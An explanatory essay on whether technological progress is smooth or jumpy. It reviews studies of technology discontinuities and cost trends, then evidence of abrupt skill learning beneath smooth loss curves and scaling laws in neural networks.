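Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, found that standard fits put the ceiling too low on average, and that this bias can persist even when the data cover 30% of the curve. To correct for it, he generates artificial histories with a known ceiling and realistic growth and noise, fits them in the usual way, and measures how far the estimated ceilings fall below the known one. The correction reduces the average error, although individual estimates still vary widely.

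Evidence from other technologies can fill some of the gaps in a technology's early data. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) collected the histories of 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found that their S-curves had very similar, asymmetric shapes. They used this regularity to forecast each technology's adoption from only part of its own history. Their central forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the real outcome, even when made at 5% of eventual adoption and decades in advance.

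This is much better than fitting a curve to one series, but it applies to technologies that completed an S-curve, so the sample would leave out any that failed halfway or whose growth a government stopped. The 5% starting point is clear in hindsight, but a forecaster working at the time can't know whether a technology has reached 5% or 50% of its ceiling. Uncertainty about technologies that are still growing remains large. For solar power in 2050, the 90% prediction interval runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year.

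The 120 histories also describe adoption, which differs from performance. Adoption spreads in similar ways for different products, as people copy each other and prices fall. It often has a natural ceiling, because a household needs only so many refrigerators and a market share can't exceed 100%. The limit on performance depends instead on physics, cost and demand. Adoption can grow while performance stays the same. Airliners have cruised at around 900 km/h since the 1960s, while passenger numbers have grown many times over. A method for predicting how many people will adopt a technology can't predict whether a faster or cheaper successor will appear.

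For the performance of a single technology, engineering can sometimes reveal the ceiling much earlier than a fitted curve. Electrons in a circular collider lose energy on every turn in proportion to E⁴/R, where E is the beam energy and R is the ring's radius. Suppose that building the ring costs aR and replacing the lost energy costs bE⁴/R, with a and b constant. The total is lowest when the two costs are equal:

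R = E² × √(b/a), total cost = 2E² × √(ab)

Doubling the energy therefore requires a ring four times as large and four times as expensive. Panofsky and Breidenbach concluded from this in 1999 that CERN's 27-kilometre electron–positron collider, with beams of nearly 100 GeV, would probably be the most powerful circular electron collider ever built. No one has built a more powerful one since. CERN has proposed a successor with beams of up to 182.5 GeV. The same rule implies a ring of about 90 kilometres for that energy, and the proposed ring is 91 kilometres around. It can set a new record only if governments pay for it.

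## What systematic surveys of technology data find about jumps

Accelerators, computers and aircraft are famous partly because their histories are dramatic, so they can't show how common jumps are in technology generally. Three groups of researchers have studied data on dozens of technologies, and their results seem to conflict. Marketing scholars found that technologies mostly stay at the same level and then jump. AI Impacts found a few enormous jumps, but also many trends without any. Economists found that one simple model could describe the falling costs of products as different as transistors and beer.

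### Long waits and sudden steps

Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested the S-curve theory in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), using 14 technologies from four markets. According to the theory, each technology's performance should follow a single S-shaped curve. They found steps instead, with sharp improvements after long periods of no improvement. A manager who believed in the S-curve could easily mistake one of these flat periods for the final plateau.

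In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) turned this pattern into a forecasting model called Step And Wait (SAW). They collected 804 yearly observations of 25 technologies in six markets: lighting, computer memory, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries. For each technology, they recorded the best performance of any product on sale, measured by the feature that mattered most to buyers, such as dots per square inch for printers. They counted any improvement, however small, as a step.

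The model draws the size of each step and the length of each wait at random from gamma distributions. For technology i, the expected values are:

expected step = M × a_i × exp(r × wait before the step + other factors)

expected wait = W × b_i × exp(s × size of the last step + other factors)

M and W are the same for every technology, while a_i and b_i let each have its own typical step and wait. Longer waits lead to larger steps if r is positive, and larger steps lead to longer waits if s is positive. The other factors include the year the technology reached the market and the number of rivals it has.

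Most technologies have taken too few steps for a reliable estimate of a_i, so the model also uses data from the others. If the other factors are left out and r is zero, the predicted size of the next step is a weighted average:

predicted step = w × (the technology's own average step) + (1 − w) × (the typical step across technologies)

w = Mn / (Mn + h − 1)

Here n is the number of steps the technology has taken so far, and h is larger when technologies are more alike. A brand-new technology has n = 0, so its forecast depends entirely on the others. As its own record grows, w approaches 1.

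The median technology in the sample improved by about 68% per step, and its steps came about four and a half years apart. Individual technologies varied widely, as the next table shows. The last column shows how large a step would have to be to count as a ten-year discontinuity by AI Impacts' method, if it came after the usual wait.

| Technology | Typical step | Typical wait | Step needed for a ten-year discontinuity |
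|---|---|---|---|
| Incandescent lamps | 1.12-fold | 19.7 years | 1.18-fold |
| Magnetic memory | 1.4-fold | 1.3 years | 23-fold |
| Liquid-crystal monitors | 1.6-fold | 3.3 years | 7.5-fold |
| Optical memory | 3.6-fold | 10.8 years | 12-fold |
| Copper and aluminium cables | 12-fold | 5.2 years | 1,400-fold |

None of the typical steps is a discontinuity. The incandescent lamp's 12% step equals about 20 years of its average progress, but it also takes about 20 years to arrive. The threshold for a substantial discontinuity is much lower in a slow field. An 18% step would reach it for lamps, while magnetic memory would need a 23-fold step.

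To test the model, Sood and colleagues withheld the last five years of each record and compared SAW's forecasts with those of eight other methods. The table gives the median error in natural logarithms, so 0.20 means a forecast was typically off by about 22%.

| Model | Predicted path | Error from past performance alone | Error with other factors included |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAW | Steps and waits | 0.20 | 0.13 |
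| No change | Flat | 0.24 | – |
| Gupta | Steps and waits | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Logistic | S-curve | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Bass | S-curve | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gompertz | S-curve | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Tobit II | Irregular steps | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Exponential | Constant growth | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Regression on yearly changes | Irregular | – | 0.55 |

SAW had the smallest median error in both columns, but when the models used only past performance, a forecast of no change came second. SAW was also the best or joint best model for ten individual technologies. For five of those, its error was zero because it correctly predicted that the record wouldn't change during the test years. Much of SAW's advantage therefore comes from correctly predicting when there will be no progress. It was much worse at predicting some of the leaps. For magneto-optical memory, its forecasts were off by a factor of five on average.

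The exponential model came last among those that used only past performance. This counts against using a smooth curve to forecast a single technology five years ahead, because five years is only slightly longer than the typical wait between jumps. Over 50 years, the same technology would make about eleven jumps, and the waits between them would matter much less.

### Jumps ahead of the trend

AI Impacts looked for discontinuities, which it defined as jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. These are rarer than steps. It calculated the previous rate as the average growth between the last data point before the jump and the point where the researcher thought the current trend began, so the result depends on the researcher's judgment. When a trend sped up, AI Impacts normally used the new rate only from the third data point onward. It called a discontinuity robust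 if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from an established trend.

AI Impacts examined 37 trends and found ten events that caused robust discontinuities, each equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. They include the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and the George Washington Bridge. Another five events caused robust discontinuities of between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 were at least ten years ahead of the best-guess trend, but the earlier data were too unclear for these jumps to be remarkable.

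The steamship *Great Eastern* shows how much the choice of trend matters. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the Royal Navy's largest ships, which AI Impacts used to estimate the trend, had been growing faster than exponentially. Against that faster trend, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. The faster curve fitted the past data well, but it could not have continued because it would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s.

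Nuclear weapons were a discontinuity whether the earlier trend in explosives was exponential or linear, but the size of the discontinuity depends on which trend is used. An explosive's relative effectiveness is the weight of TNT needed to do the same work as one unit of weight of that explosive. It rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, then to about 4,500 with the first nuclear weapons. On a logarithmic scale, the earlier improvement was ln(4), or 1.4, and the nuclear jump was ln(2,250), or 7.7, so the jump would have taken about 5,600 years at the old exponential rate. AI Impacts puts the discontinuity at about 7,000 years. If the old trend was linear, at 1.5 units per thousand years, the jump would have taken about three million years.

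The jump to nuclear weapons supplied about 85% of the progress in the series, measured on a logarithmic scale. The effective number of jumps therefore can't exceed 1.4, however many small improvements chemists made over the centuries. Engineers also had no weak early version to improve gradually, because a nuclear chain reaction dies out if there is too little material. But AI Impacts found no clear evidence that the first nuclear weapons improved explosive power per dollar, so an army that cared only about cost might have seen no jump.

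The jump produced by the first non-stop transatlantic flight had a different cause. In 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in about 16 hours, at roughly four times the average speed of the fastest ocean liner. AI Impacts calculates that this put the record for crossing the Atlantic 351 years ahead of its trend. The jump was so large because aircraft had been getting faster for years before one could cross the ocean non-stop. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft could fly at about 30 mph, roughly the speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have beaten the trend for ships by only about six years.

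But the earliest aircraft could fly only a few hundred feet, and the crossing required about 1,600 miles. The record therefore measured:

crossing speed = highest speed among vehicles with a range of at least 1,600 miles

Between 1903 and 1919, the speed of the relevant aircraft rose from about 30 to 122 mph, an average of 9% a year. This progress counted only when their range passed the threshold, so it all counted at once. In airspeed itself, AI Impacts found only one substantial discontinuity between 1903 and 1976, equal to 19 years of progress at the past rate.

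Sometimes a threshold makes a jump inevitable. An intercontinental missile has no power for most of its flight, so it must start fast enough to reach the other side. On a flat Earth without air resistance, a missile launched at 45 degrees with speed v travels a distance R = v²/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Its horizontal speed is then:

v/√2 = √(gR/2)

For 1,600 miles, this gives about 6,900 knots. The previous record for carrying a military payload across the Atlantic was 288 knots, so any ballistic missile that could make the crossing would far exceed it. The Soviet R-7 broke the record in 1957 at about 10,000 knots, roughly 500 years ahead of the trend. Someone who had followed the range of rockets could have predicted a jump in crossing speed that was not foreseeable from the speed record alone.

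The number of discontinuities also varied with the type of measure. AI Impacts found 88, counting an event once for each trend it affected. Of these, 73 were in the 16 trends that tracked a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. The six trends that came closer to a product's purpose, such as cotton ginned per person per day, had only two, each equal to less than a century of progress at the previous rate. The difference is probably smaller than these counts suggest, because several of the 16 trends measured the height of buildings in slightly different ways, and a single tower could count in all of them. Still, an engineer can double one feature by sacrificing others. The *Great Eastern* apparently never filled its cargo holds, and it ran at a loss for years.

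### When growth also speeds up

A discontinuity can be a single leap or the start of faster growth. AI Impacts found that 15 of the trends it studied had at least one sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of those, such a change coincided with a discontinuity. It suggests that a discontinuity may therefore be a warning of more fast progress, but calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

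Part of the pattern follows from the method, which can count a faster rate of progress as a jump. Before 1987, the highest temperature at which any known material could superconduct, or carry electricity without resistance, rose by 0.41 kelvin a year. Afterwards it rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. One year at the new rate equals almost 14 years at the old one, so it would count as a discontinuity of about 13 years even if progress at the new rate were perfectly smooth. If readings were five years apart, the rate would only have to triple to produce a ten-year discontinuity.

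The superconductors also included a real leap, since YBa2Cu3O7, the material that began the faster period, was 140 years ahead of the old trend. Other leaps were followed by long periods without further progress. Egyptian builders raised the height record from 62.5 metres to 146.5 within about a century of the Pyramid of Djoser, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years.

### Costs that fall with random noise

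Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, took a different approach and modelled the ordinary irregularity of progress. They started with yearly costs or prices for 66 technologies, most of them chemicals, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Their basic model is a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year − g + noise

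Here g is the average yearly fall in the logarithm of cost, and the noise has an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. As with independent random jumps, later years don't offset an unusually good or bad year.

The noise is large. Across the 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that σ was about 0.02 + 0.76g. If costs fall by an average of 10% a year, σ is about 9.6 percentage points, almost as large as the average fall. The next table gives their estimates for six technologies, along with the chance that costs rise in any one year if the noise is normally distributed.

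| Technology | Average yearly fall (g) | Noise (σ) | Noise relative to fall | Chance of an increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 2% |
| US cars | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 5% |
| Hard disks | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.6 | 4% |
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 16% |
| Solar modules | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Aluminium | 0.02 | 0.08 | 4.0 | 40% |

These technologies look smooth only over long periods. For one with g = 0.10, the yearly fall typically differs from its average by 96% of that average. If the yearly deviations were independent, the figure over 25 years would be about 19%. But Farmer and Lafond found that above-average years tend to follow each other, which raises the 25-year figure to about 26%.

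The ratio of variance to mean gives a rough idea of how large the underlying jumps could be. If all the noise came from equal jumps at random times, a technology with g = 0.10 would have about one jump a year, each cutting costs by roughly 9%. If we allow for runs of good and bad years, the cuts would be about 16% and a little less than two years apart. Both sizes are probably too high. Costs sometimes rise, and improvements can't cause that, so some of the noise must come from things like the price of raw materials.

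The same reasoning can show whether fast technologies improve more often or in larger jumps. σ would grow with the square root of g if they had more jumps of the same size, and in proportion to g if they had larger jumps at the same rate. In Farmer and Lafond's alternative fit, on logarithmic scales, σ grows as g to the power of 0.72, roughly midway between the exponents of 0.5 and 1 expected in these two cases. So fast technologies may have both larger and more frequent jumps. Farmer and Lafond instead suggest that investors may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that faster improvement may amplify fluctuations.

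Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies by testing for significant improvement, which also affects the relationship. A technology with a small average fall and a lot of noise is unlikely to pass. US corn, for example, had a fall of about 2% a year and noise of 17%, so they left it out. The full range of technologies is therefore noisier than the formula suggests.

To test the model, Farmer and Lafond repeatedly pretended to be at some date in the past, estimated g from the five most recent yearly changes, and forecast up to 20 years ahead. With independent noise, the variance of the forecast error is:

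σ² × (T + T²/m)

Here T is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate g. The first term comes from the noise that accumulates over those T years, and the second comes from error in the estimated slope. With m = 5 and T = 20, the terms are 20 and 80, so slope error accounts for four-fifths of the error variance.

The errors of the 6,391 forecasts grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts. Adding correlation between neighbouring years removed most of the gap. Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of a heavy tail. They knew of several abrupt changes of trend in their data, but these were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts.

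Even a well-tested forecasting model can leave a wide range of possible prices. Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and the model's central forecast for 2030 is about $0.15, with a 95% range from about $0.02 to $1.13. Farmer and Lafond put the probability that the price in 2030 will be higher than in 2013 at roughly 5%.

*How Well Do Experience Curves Predict Technological Progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2018) examined whether production data improve cost forecasts. It tested Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, on 51 products and technologies. If cumulative production grows exponentially, this law also implies an exponential fall in cost, so its forecasts are often similar to those from a simple time trend. Lafond and colleagues found that the two methods' errors usually had the same sign and a similar size.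 Production data therefore explained little of the irregularity that the time trend had missed.

### Why the results seem to clash

The studies measure technology at different levels. Sood and colleagues followed individual technologies, such as liquid-crystal and plasma monitors. Each of the five monitor technologies in their sample typically went three to five years between steps, so each seems stuck most of the time. But with all five on the market, the group would take about 1.2 steps a year, each raising its average performance by only about 10%. The price of a solar module is an even broader measure because it reflects many manufacturers and many separate improvements in materials and production. Farmer and Lafond's data could therefore look fairly regular even if every improvement behind them was abrupt.

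AI Impacts mostly tracked the best performance by any technology at a given function, such as crossing the Atlantic. This leaves out what happens to the other technologies. For example, liquid-crystal monitors overtook cathode-ray tubes in resolution in 1996, fell behind again, and took the lead for good in 2001. A record of the best available resolution would include only the improvements in whichever type was ahead.

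The measures also create some of the difference. A record stays flat until someone beats it, so the waits in Sood and colleagues' data don't prove that progress stopped. Engineers may have improved a monitor every month in the laboratory while the company waited three years to release the next model. Sood and colleagues acknowledge that they assume no small improvements between steps. They counted only products on sale, which is reasonable for a study of what buyers can get, but it can make gradual engineering progress look like a series of jumps.

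Yearly averages can instead make a sudden cost drop look gradual. Many of Farmer and Lafond's figures are averages over a year, so a price cut in July lowers that year's average partway and the next year's the rest of the way. This creates a correlation between price changes in neighbouring years. For a price that moves at random, the correlation is about 0.25. The version of the model that best matches Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors implies about 0.45, so averaging probably explains only part of the pattern.

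AI Impacts started with about 90 suggestions of technologies that might have advanced discontinuously and chose those likely to contain large jumps. It therefore treats its results as a loose upper limit on how common discontinuities are. Even so, 18 of the 38 trends on its results page had no discontinuity equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate, and large robust discontinuities accounted for 14% of total progress on average.

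These large jumps are rare enough that Farmer and Lafond's data could easily contain none. AI Impacts found an average of about 0.001 large robust discontinuities per trend per year. Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies provide about 1,000 technology-years, so at that rate we would expect about one large jump in their data. The chance of finding none would be about 37%, and higher still if ordinary technologies jump less often than the ones AI Impacts picked. Their data can therefore show that most technologies go decades without a large jump, but can't rule out a rate of one per technology every thousand years.

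## Abrupt learning beneath smooth loss curves in neural networks

Historical records of technology often leave out the weak early versions of each component. Neural networks leave a much better record, because researchers can save copies of a network throughout its training and test each copy on any task. They can also retrain the network with more data, at a different size or from a different random start. They can therefore check directly whether a smooth trend consists of jumps.

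### Loss and scaling laws

A language model reads text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of 1/2 costs one bit and a probability of 1/1,024 costs ten. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the average loss. Scaling laws describe how this average falls as developers use more parameters, data or computing power. It usually follows a power law:

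L(N) = E + A × N^(−b)

Here N is the number of parameters and b is the scaling exponent. E is the loss that no model could avoid, because text is never fully predictable. The rest is the reducible loss, which forms a straight line when plotted against N on logarithmic axes.

### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that this smooth law comes from skills that a network either has or lacks. They call these skills quanta. A skill might be a single fact or a method for adding numbers. The model assumes that networks learn the most frequently useful skills first, and that the share of tokens that depend on the k-th skill follows a power law:

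p_k = k^−(a+1) / ζ(a+1)

The exponent a sets how quickly skills become rarer, and ζ(a+1) is the sum of k^−(a+1) over all k, which makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose that each token depends on one skill, and that learning the skill cuts the loss on those tokens by h. After n skills, the remaining reducible loss is:

h × Σ p_k (over all k > n) ≈ h × n^(−a) / [a × ζ(a+1)]

The approximation replaces the sum with the integral of k^−(a+1) from n to infinity, which is n^(−a)/a. Loss therefore falls as a power of the number of skills learned, even though the network learns each one abruptly. The next skill removes about a/n of the remaining loss. With a = 1 and n = 100, that is about 1%, too little to see on a normal chart.

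| Skills learned | Reducible loss left (a = 1) | Share the next skill removes (a = 1) | Reducible loss left (a = 0.083) | Share the next skill removes (a = 0.083) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 61% | 100% | 7.9% |
| 1 | 39% | 39% | 92% | 4.1% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 8.7% | 78% | 0.75% |
| 100 | 0.60% | 0.99% | 65% | 0.08% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 0.10% | 54% | 0.008% |

With a = 1, the sizes of the skills have a heavy tail, and the largest skill accounts for 61% of the total reduction in loss. If the network learned these skills in random order, its loss would drop sharply when it reached the largest one. The curve becomes smooth because the network learns the large skills early, leaving only small ones. After the network has learned n skills, the effective number of remaining jumps is about n(2a + 1)/a², which is 300 for a = 1 and n = 100.

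The scaling exponent depends on what limits the number of skills a network learns. If parameters are the limit and each skill takes up the same number of them, n is proportional to N, and b equals a. If data is the limit and the network needs some minimum number of examples to learn a skill, it must see enough text for the rarest skill it learns to appear that often. The number of skills then grows as the amount of data to the power 1/(a+1), so loss falls with an exponent of a/(a+1). With a = 1, learning twice as many skills takes twice the parameters but four times the data. The exponent for training time is also a/(a+1) if the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency.

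### How one skill can appear suddenly

The quantization model assumes that networks learn skills abruptly, but doesn't explain why they would. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a mechanism that works even in a very simple network. Suppose the network multiplies an input by two weights, u and v, one in each layer, and the product uv has to reach a target S. Training by gradient descent repeatedly changes each weight in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. The rates of change are:

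du/dt = m × v × (S − uv), dv/dt = m × u × (S − uv)

Here m is the average squared size of the input, which is larger for skills that come up more often. Each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other, so when both are tiny, neither moves much. If they start out equal, their product y = uv obeys:

dy/dt = 2m × y × (S − y)

This is the equation of a logistic curve with ceiling S and width 1/(2mS). If the product starts at a thousandth of its target, it reaches 10% after 4.7 widths and 90% after 9.1. The skill therefore looks absent for the first half of that time and is nearly complete by the end. With a single weight instead of two, the skill would start improving immediately and then slow down.

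If one skill's value of m is half another's, its learning curve starts to rise after twice the delay and takes twice as long to rise. The curves for frequent and rare skills therefore have the same shape on a logarithmic time axis. Nam and colleagues report that an extended version of this simple model, calibrated on one skill, accurately predicted when a real two-layer network would learn the others. But the skills were built into the model, while the real network had to discover them, so the model explains when the network learns skills better than it explains how the network discovers them.

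### Tests with known skills

Michaud and colleagues tested their theory on an artificial problem called multitask sparse parity. Each input contains 100 random data bits and 500 control bits. Exactly one control bit is on, and it selects one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask has its own three data bits, and the network has to compute whether an odd number of them are 1. A network that has identified only two of the three bits still can't do better than guessing.

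The kth subtask's frequency was proportional to k^(−1.4), which corresponds to a = 0.4. The researchers trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons on between 10,000 and 5 million examples. The loss on each subtask plateaued and then dropped, usually earlier for more frequent subtasks. The average loss followed a power law. The results were noisier when they varied network size instead of the amount of data, possibly because a network's random starting weights influence which skills it learns.

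Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, trained a network on 64 parity tasks, each with two relevant bits, to measure how much smoother the average loss can be than the losses on individual tasks. The fall in the average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the fall for the median task. The network generally learned more frequent tasks earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time.

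In another experiment, each of 32 tasks combined two parities, one private to that task and one shared by all the tasks. The answer was 0 only if both parities were 1. A network that has learned neither parity can predict only that the answer is 1 three-quarters of the time, which gives a loss of 0.81 bits. Once it has learned the private parity, it can predict the answer exactly when that parity is 0 but only at chance when it is 1, so the average loss is 0.5 bits. The loss on the task that Minniti and colleagues plotted levelled off close to this value, then fell again when the network learned the shared parity. A skill with several parts can therefore appear in stages even if the network learns each part suddenly.

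These results also show why frequency alone can't determine the order of learning. A network may have to learn to square numbers before it can calculate x^8 by squaring three times. Minniti and colleagues therefore estimate the time needed to learn a skill by dividing its difficulty, given what the network has already learned, by its frequency.

The researchers then varied the frequency exponent and checked the predicted scaling laws. The measured exponents for network size were within 6% of the predictions. The exponents for data were off by 10% to 27% and depended on which part of the curve the researchers fitted. These tests all used problems with built-in separate skills, so they show that the mechanism can produce a scaling law, but not that it does so in language models.

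In a task slightly closer to language, Minniti and colleagues trained a three-layer Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to turn digits such as 346 into words. They extracted 13 candidate skills from saved copies of the network. Three developed almost entirely before the first copy was saved, and the others followed in separate bands, roughly between training steps 250 and 1,500. The training set had only 300 numbers, and a short set of rules solves the whole task. The method hasn't yet been tried on ordinary text.

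### Jumps inside language models

In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found that induction heads formed in real language models within a short period early in training. An induction head is a part of a Transformer that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same thing will follow it again. If an article has mentioned "Professor Okafor", for example, an induction head can help predict "Okafor" the next time "Professor" appears. When these heads formed, the models abruptly became better at using earlier text, and the average loss showed a small bump. Models with a single layer, which can't form such heads, had no bump.

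This skill was useful enough that learning it produced a visible bump in the average loss. The quantization model predicts that such bumps will occur early in training, when each new skill still removes a sizeable share of the loss. But one early bump can't show whether the long smooth stretch after it is made up of smaller ones.

Michaud and colleagues looked for these smaller jumps in Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same data. They compared seven sizes, from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, on about 10 million tokens of test text. Across the six smallest models, average loss fell as a power law in the number of parameters, with an exponent of 0.083, so a model with ten times as many parameters had about 17% lower loss. The largest model didn't fit this trend.

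Token losses near zero were the most common, but most of the average came from tokens with losses of about 5 to 10 bits. The losses did not form two groups, one for tokens whose skill the model had learned and one for the rest, as they should have if every token depended on one all-or-nothing skill. For some tokens, the loss dropped at one particular model size, but for most it improved at several sizes.

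The researchers suggest that most tokens depend on many skills. For example, predicting the end of a sentence about a chess match may take grammar, knowledge of chess and the names of the players. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because enough small steps can add up to any falling curve. Each model was also about 2.6 times the size of the next smallest on average, so a drop in loss that looks abrupt could turn out to be gradual if models of intermediate sizes were tested.

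In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) divided the loss differently, by splitting the parameters' movement at each training step into components and calculating how much each component changed the loss on each example. They then grouped examples for which a given component's effect on the loss had followed a similar course during training.

The ordinary loss of these groups fell smoothly, but some of the components changed suddenly. One group with an apparent breakthrough contained sentences in which the word after the first clause was "to" or "from". In another case, when one group's loss fell, a second group's tended to rise by a smaller amount. One of the two groups contained phrases that rename a noun, such as "my neighbour, a dentist", and the other contained similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. An average over both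 would show a modest improvement and hide the larger changes that partly cancelled. When the researchers grouped examples by their ordinary loss, they found breakthroughs only very early in training.

Grouping noisy curves by their shape can exaggerate jumps, much as Harris's simulation produced a step from rats that had learned gradually. The examples within each group share grammatical features, which provides some independent support because the researchers grouped them by how they changed during training, without using grammatical labels. A stronger test would define a grammatical construction in advance and look for its jump in a new training run.

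### Does the order stay the same?

If skills depend on each other and on their frequency in text, different models should learn them in a similar order. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models from four families, ranging from 410 million to 13 billion parameters, using 91 small tasks. The tasks included copying a word, naming a country's capital and solving simple logic problems. Thirty-eight of the 91 combined several operations, such as translating a word from Spanish and then reversing its letters.

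For each task, the researchers recorded when a model's accuracy first passed a fixed threshold. The average rank correlation between the orders in which two models learned the tasks was 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. Models learned copying first and arithmetic with several steps late. They usually learned combined tasks after the operations those tasks required.

This supports the idea that models learn tasks in a common order, even when trained on quite different text. But the agreement disappeared when the researchers set the threshold relative to each model's best score on the task. With a fixed threshold, a task on which models improve early but never score highly counts as learned late or not at all, so part of the agreement may reflect how hard the tasks are. Neither threshold shows whether learning was sudden, because a gradual curve also crosses it at a particular point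 in training.

### Runs that differ only by chance

Developers usually train only one model of each size, which can make progress across sizes look more abrupt or more regular than it is. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained many models on addition and tested them on longer sums than those in training. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, with some models handling longer sums well and others poorly.

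Suppose, for example, that five model sizes have a 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% chance of learning to add long numbers, and that models that don't learn it fail completely. The success rate averaged over many seeds rises in a straight line across the five sizes. With only one model of each size, there is a 57% chance of a single clean jump from failure to success, and a 41% chance that a larger model fails where a smaller one succeeded.

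Zhao and colleagues grouped their real models by seed, with different sizes in each group, and easily found some groups that improved smoothly with size and others that jumped. A jump may therefore occur because the larger model happened to fall in the better cluster, rather than because the skill requires a model of that size. Training several copies at each size would distinguish these explanations, but this is too expensive for the largest models.

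### Other explanations for the same power law

The power law is weak evidence for discrete skills, because several theories that don't involve such skills predict the same shape. One of these theories starts from the geometry of the data. Suppose that d numbers are enough to describe everything that matters about a piece of text. A network with N parameters can divide this d-dimensional space into about N cells, each with a width proportional to N^(−1/d). If it approximates the right answer with a linear function in each cell, its error is proportional to the width squared. If the loss is proportional to the error squared, it falls as N^(−4/d). An exponent of 0.083 would mean that d is about 48. In this theory, a larger network uses smaller cells throughout the space, and its approximation doesn't have to improve suddenly in any part of it.

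Superposition can also produce smooth loss curves. A network often has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap and interfere. Two random directions in a w-dimensional space have an average squared overlap of 1/w, so the interference falls as the network gets wider. If developers increase the number of layers in proportion to the width, the number of parameters N grows as w³, and the loss from interference falls as N^(−1/3).

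It is hard to choose between these theories using measured exponents, because the exponents depend on the estimate of the irreducible loss. Suppose a tenfold increase in parameters cuts the total loss from 3.0 to 2.5. If none of the loss is irreducible, the exponent is 0.08. If 1.7 of the loss is irreducible, the reducible part falls from 1.3 to 0.8 and the exponent is 0.21. This may partly explain why the Pythia estimate is so much lower than the 0.34 that Google DeepMind found for its Chinchilla models, since DeepMind did subtract an irreducible loss.

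The geometric and discrete explanations might each be right for different data. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* uses percolation theory, the study of how randomly linked points form connected clusters, to predict that a dataset will consist of either one dominant low-dimensional surface or many separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law. Learning would resemble gradually mapping the surface in the first case and acquiring a series of discrete skills in the second.

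Even if skills are discrete, their frequencies needn't follow a power law. In *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023), a network has to cross a barrier before it can find a better method. Suppose the time this takes grows exponentially with the barrier's height, as e^(F/c), and the heights F have an exponential distribution with mean F0. The chance that a crossing takes longer than t is then the chance that F exceeds c × ln(t), which is:

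e^(−c ln(t)/F0) = t^(−c/F0)

The waiting times follow a power law although the barriers don't.

### How quickly one skill follows another

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, accept that skills can be separate but question how long each one takes to learn. They trained a network on two parity tasks, one of which appeared a tenth as often as the other. If learning time were inversely proportional to frequency, the rare task would have taken ten times as long. It took only about twice as long, and the network made rapid progress on it only after finishing the common one.

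The training method explains this. Developers rarely use plain gradient descent and often use methods such as Adam, which rescale each parameter's change. In the simplest version of these methods, every parameter moves by the same fixed amount at each step, and the gradient determines only whether it goes up or down. Until the network has learned the common skill, that skill's much larger gradient determines almost all of these directions. Afterward, the rare skill's gradient determines them, and the parameters move just as far.

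In the resulting Domino model, the network learns skills one after another, and each takes the same time. The number of skills learned is therefore proportional to training time, and loss falls with exponent a, rather than the quantization model's a/(a+1). If a, the exponent for network size, is 0.34, the Domino model predicts an exponent of 0.34 for training on new data, and the quantization model predicts 0.25. DeepMind originally estimated this exponent at 0.28, but a later analysis of the same results gave 0.37. In multitask sparse parity, the exponents for the best-performing versions of Adam tended to fall between the two models' predictions.

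Both models can produce a smooth loss from separate skills, but they disagree about pace. Both also predict that networks won't improve with size at all if skill frequencies fall only as 1/k, as word frequencies roughly do. Liu and colleagues simulated this case with 1,000 skills whose directions in the network overlapped, and still found an exponent of about 0.34. Overlap may therefore explain part of a scaling law even when the skills are distinct.

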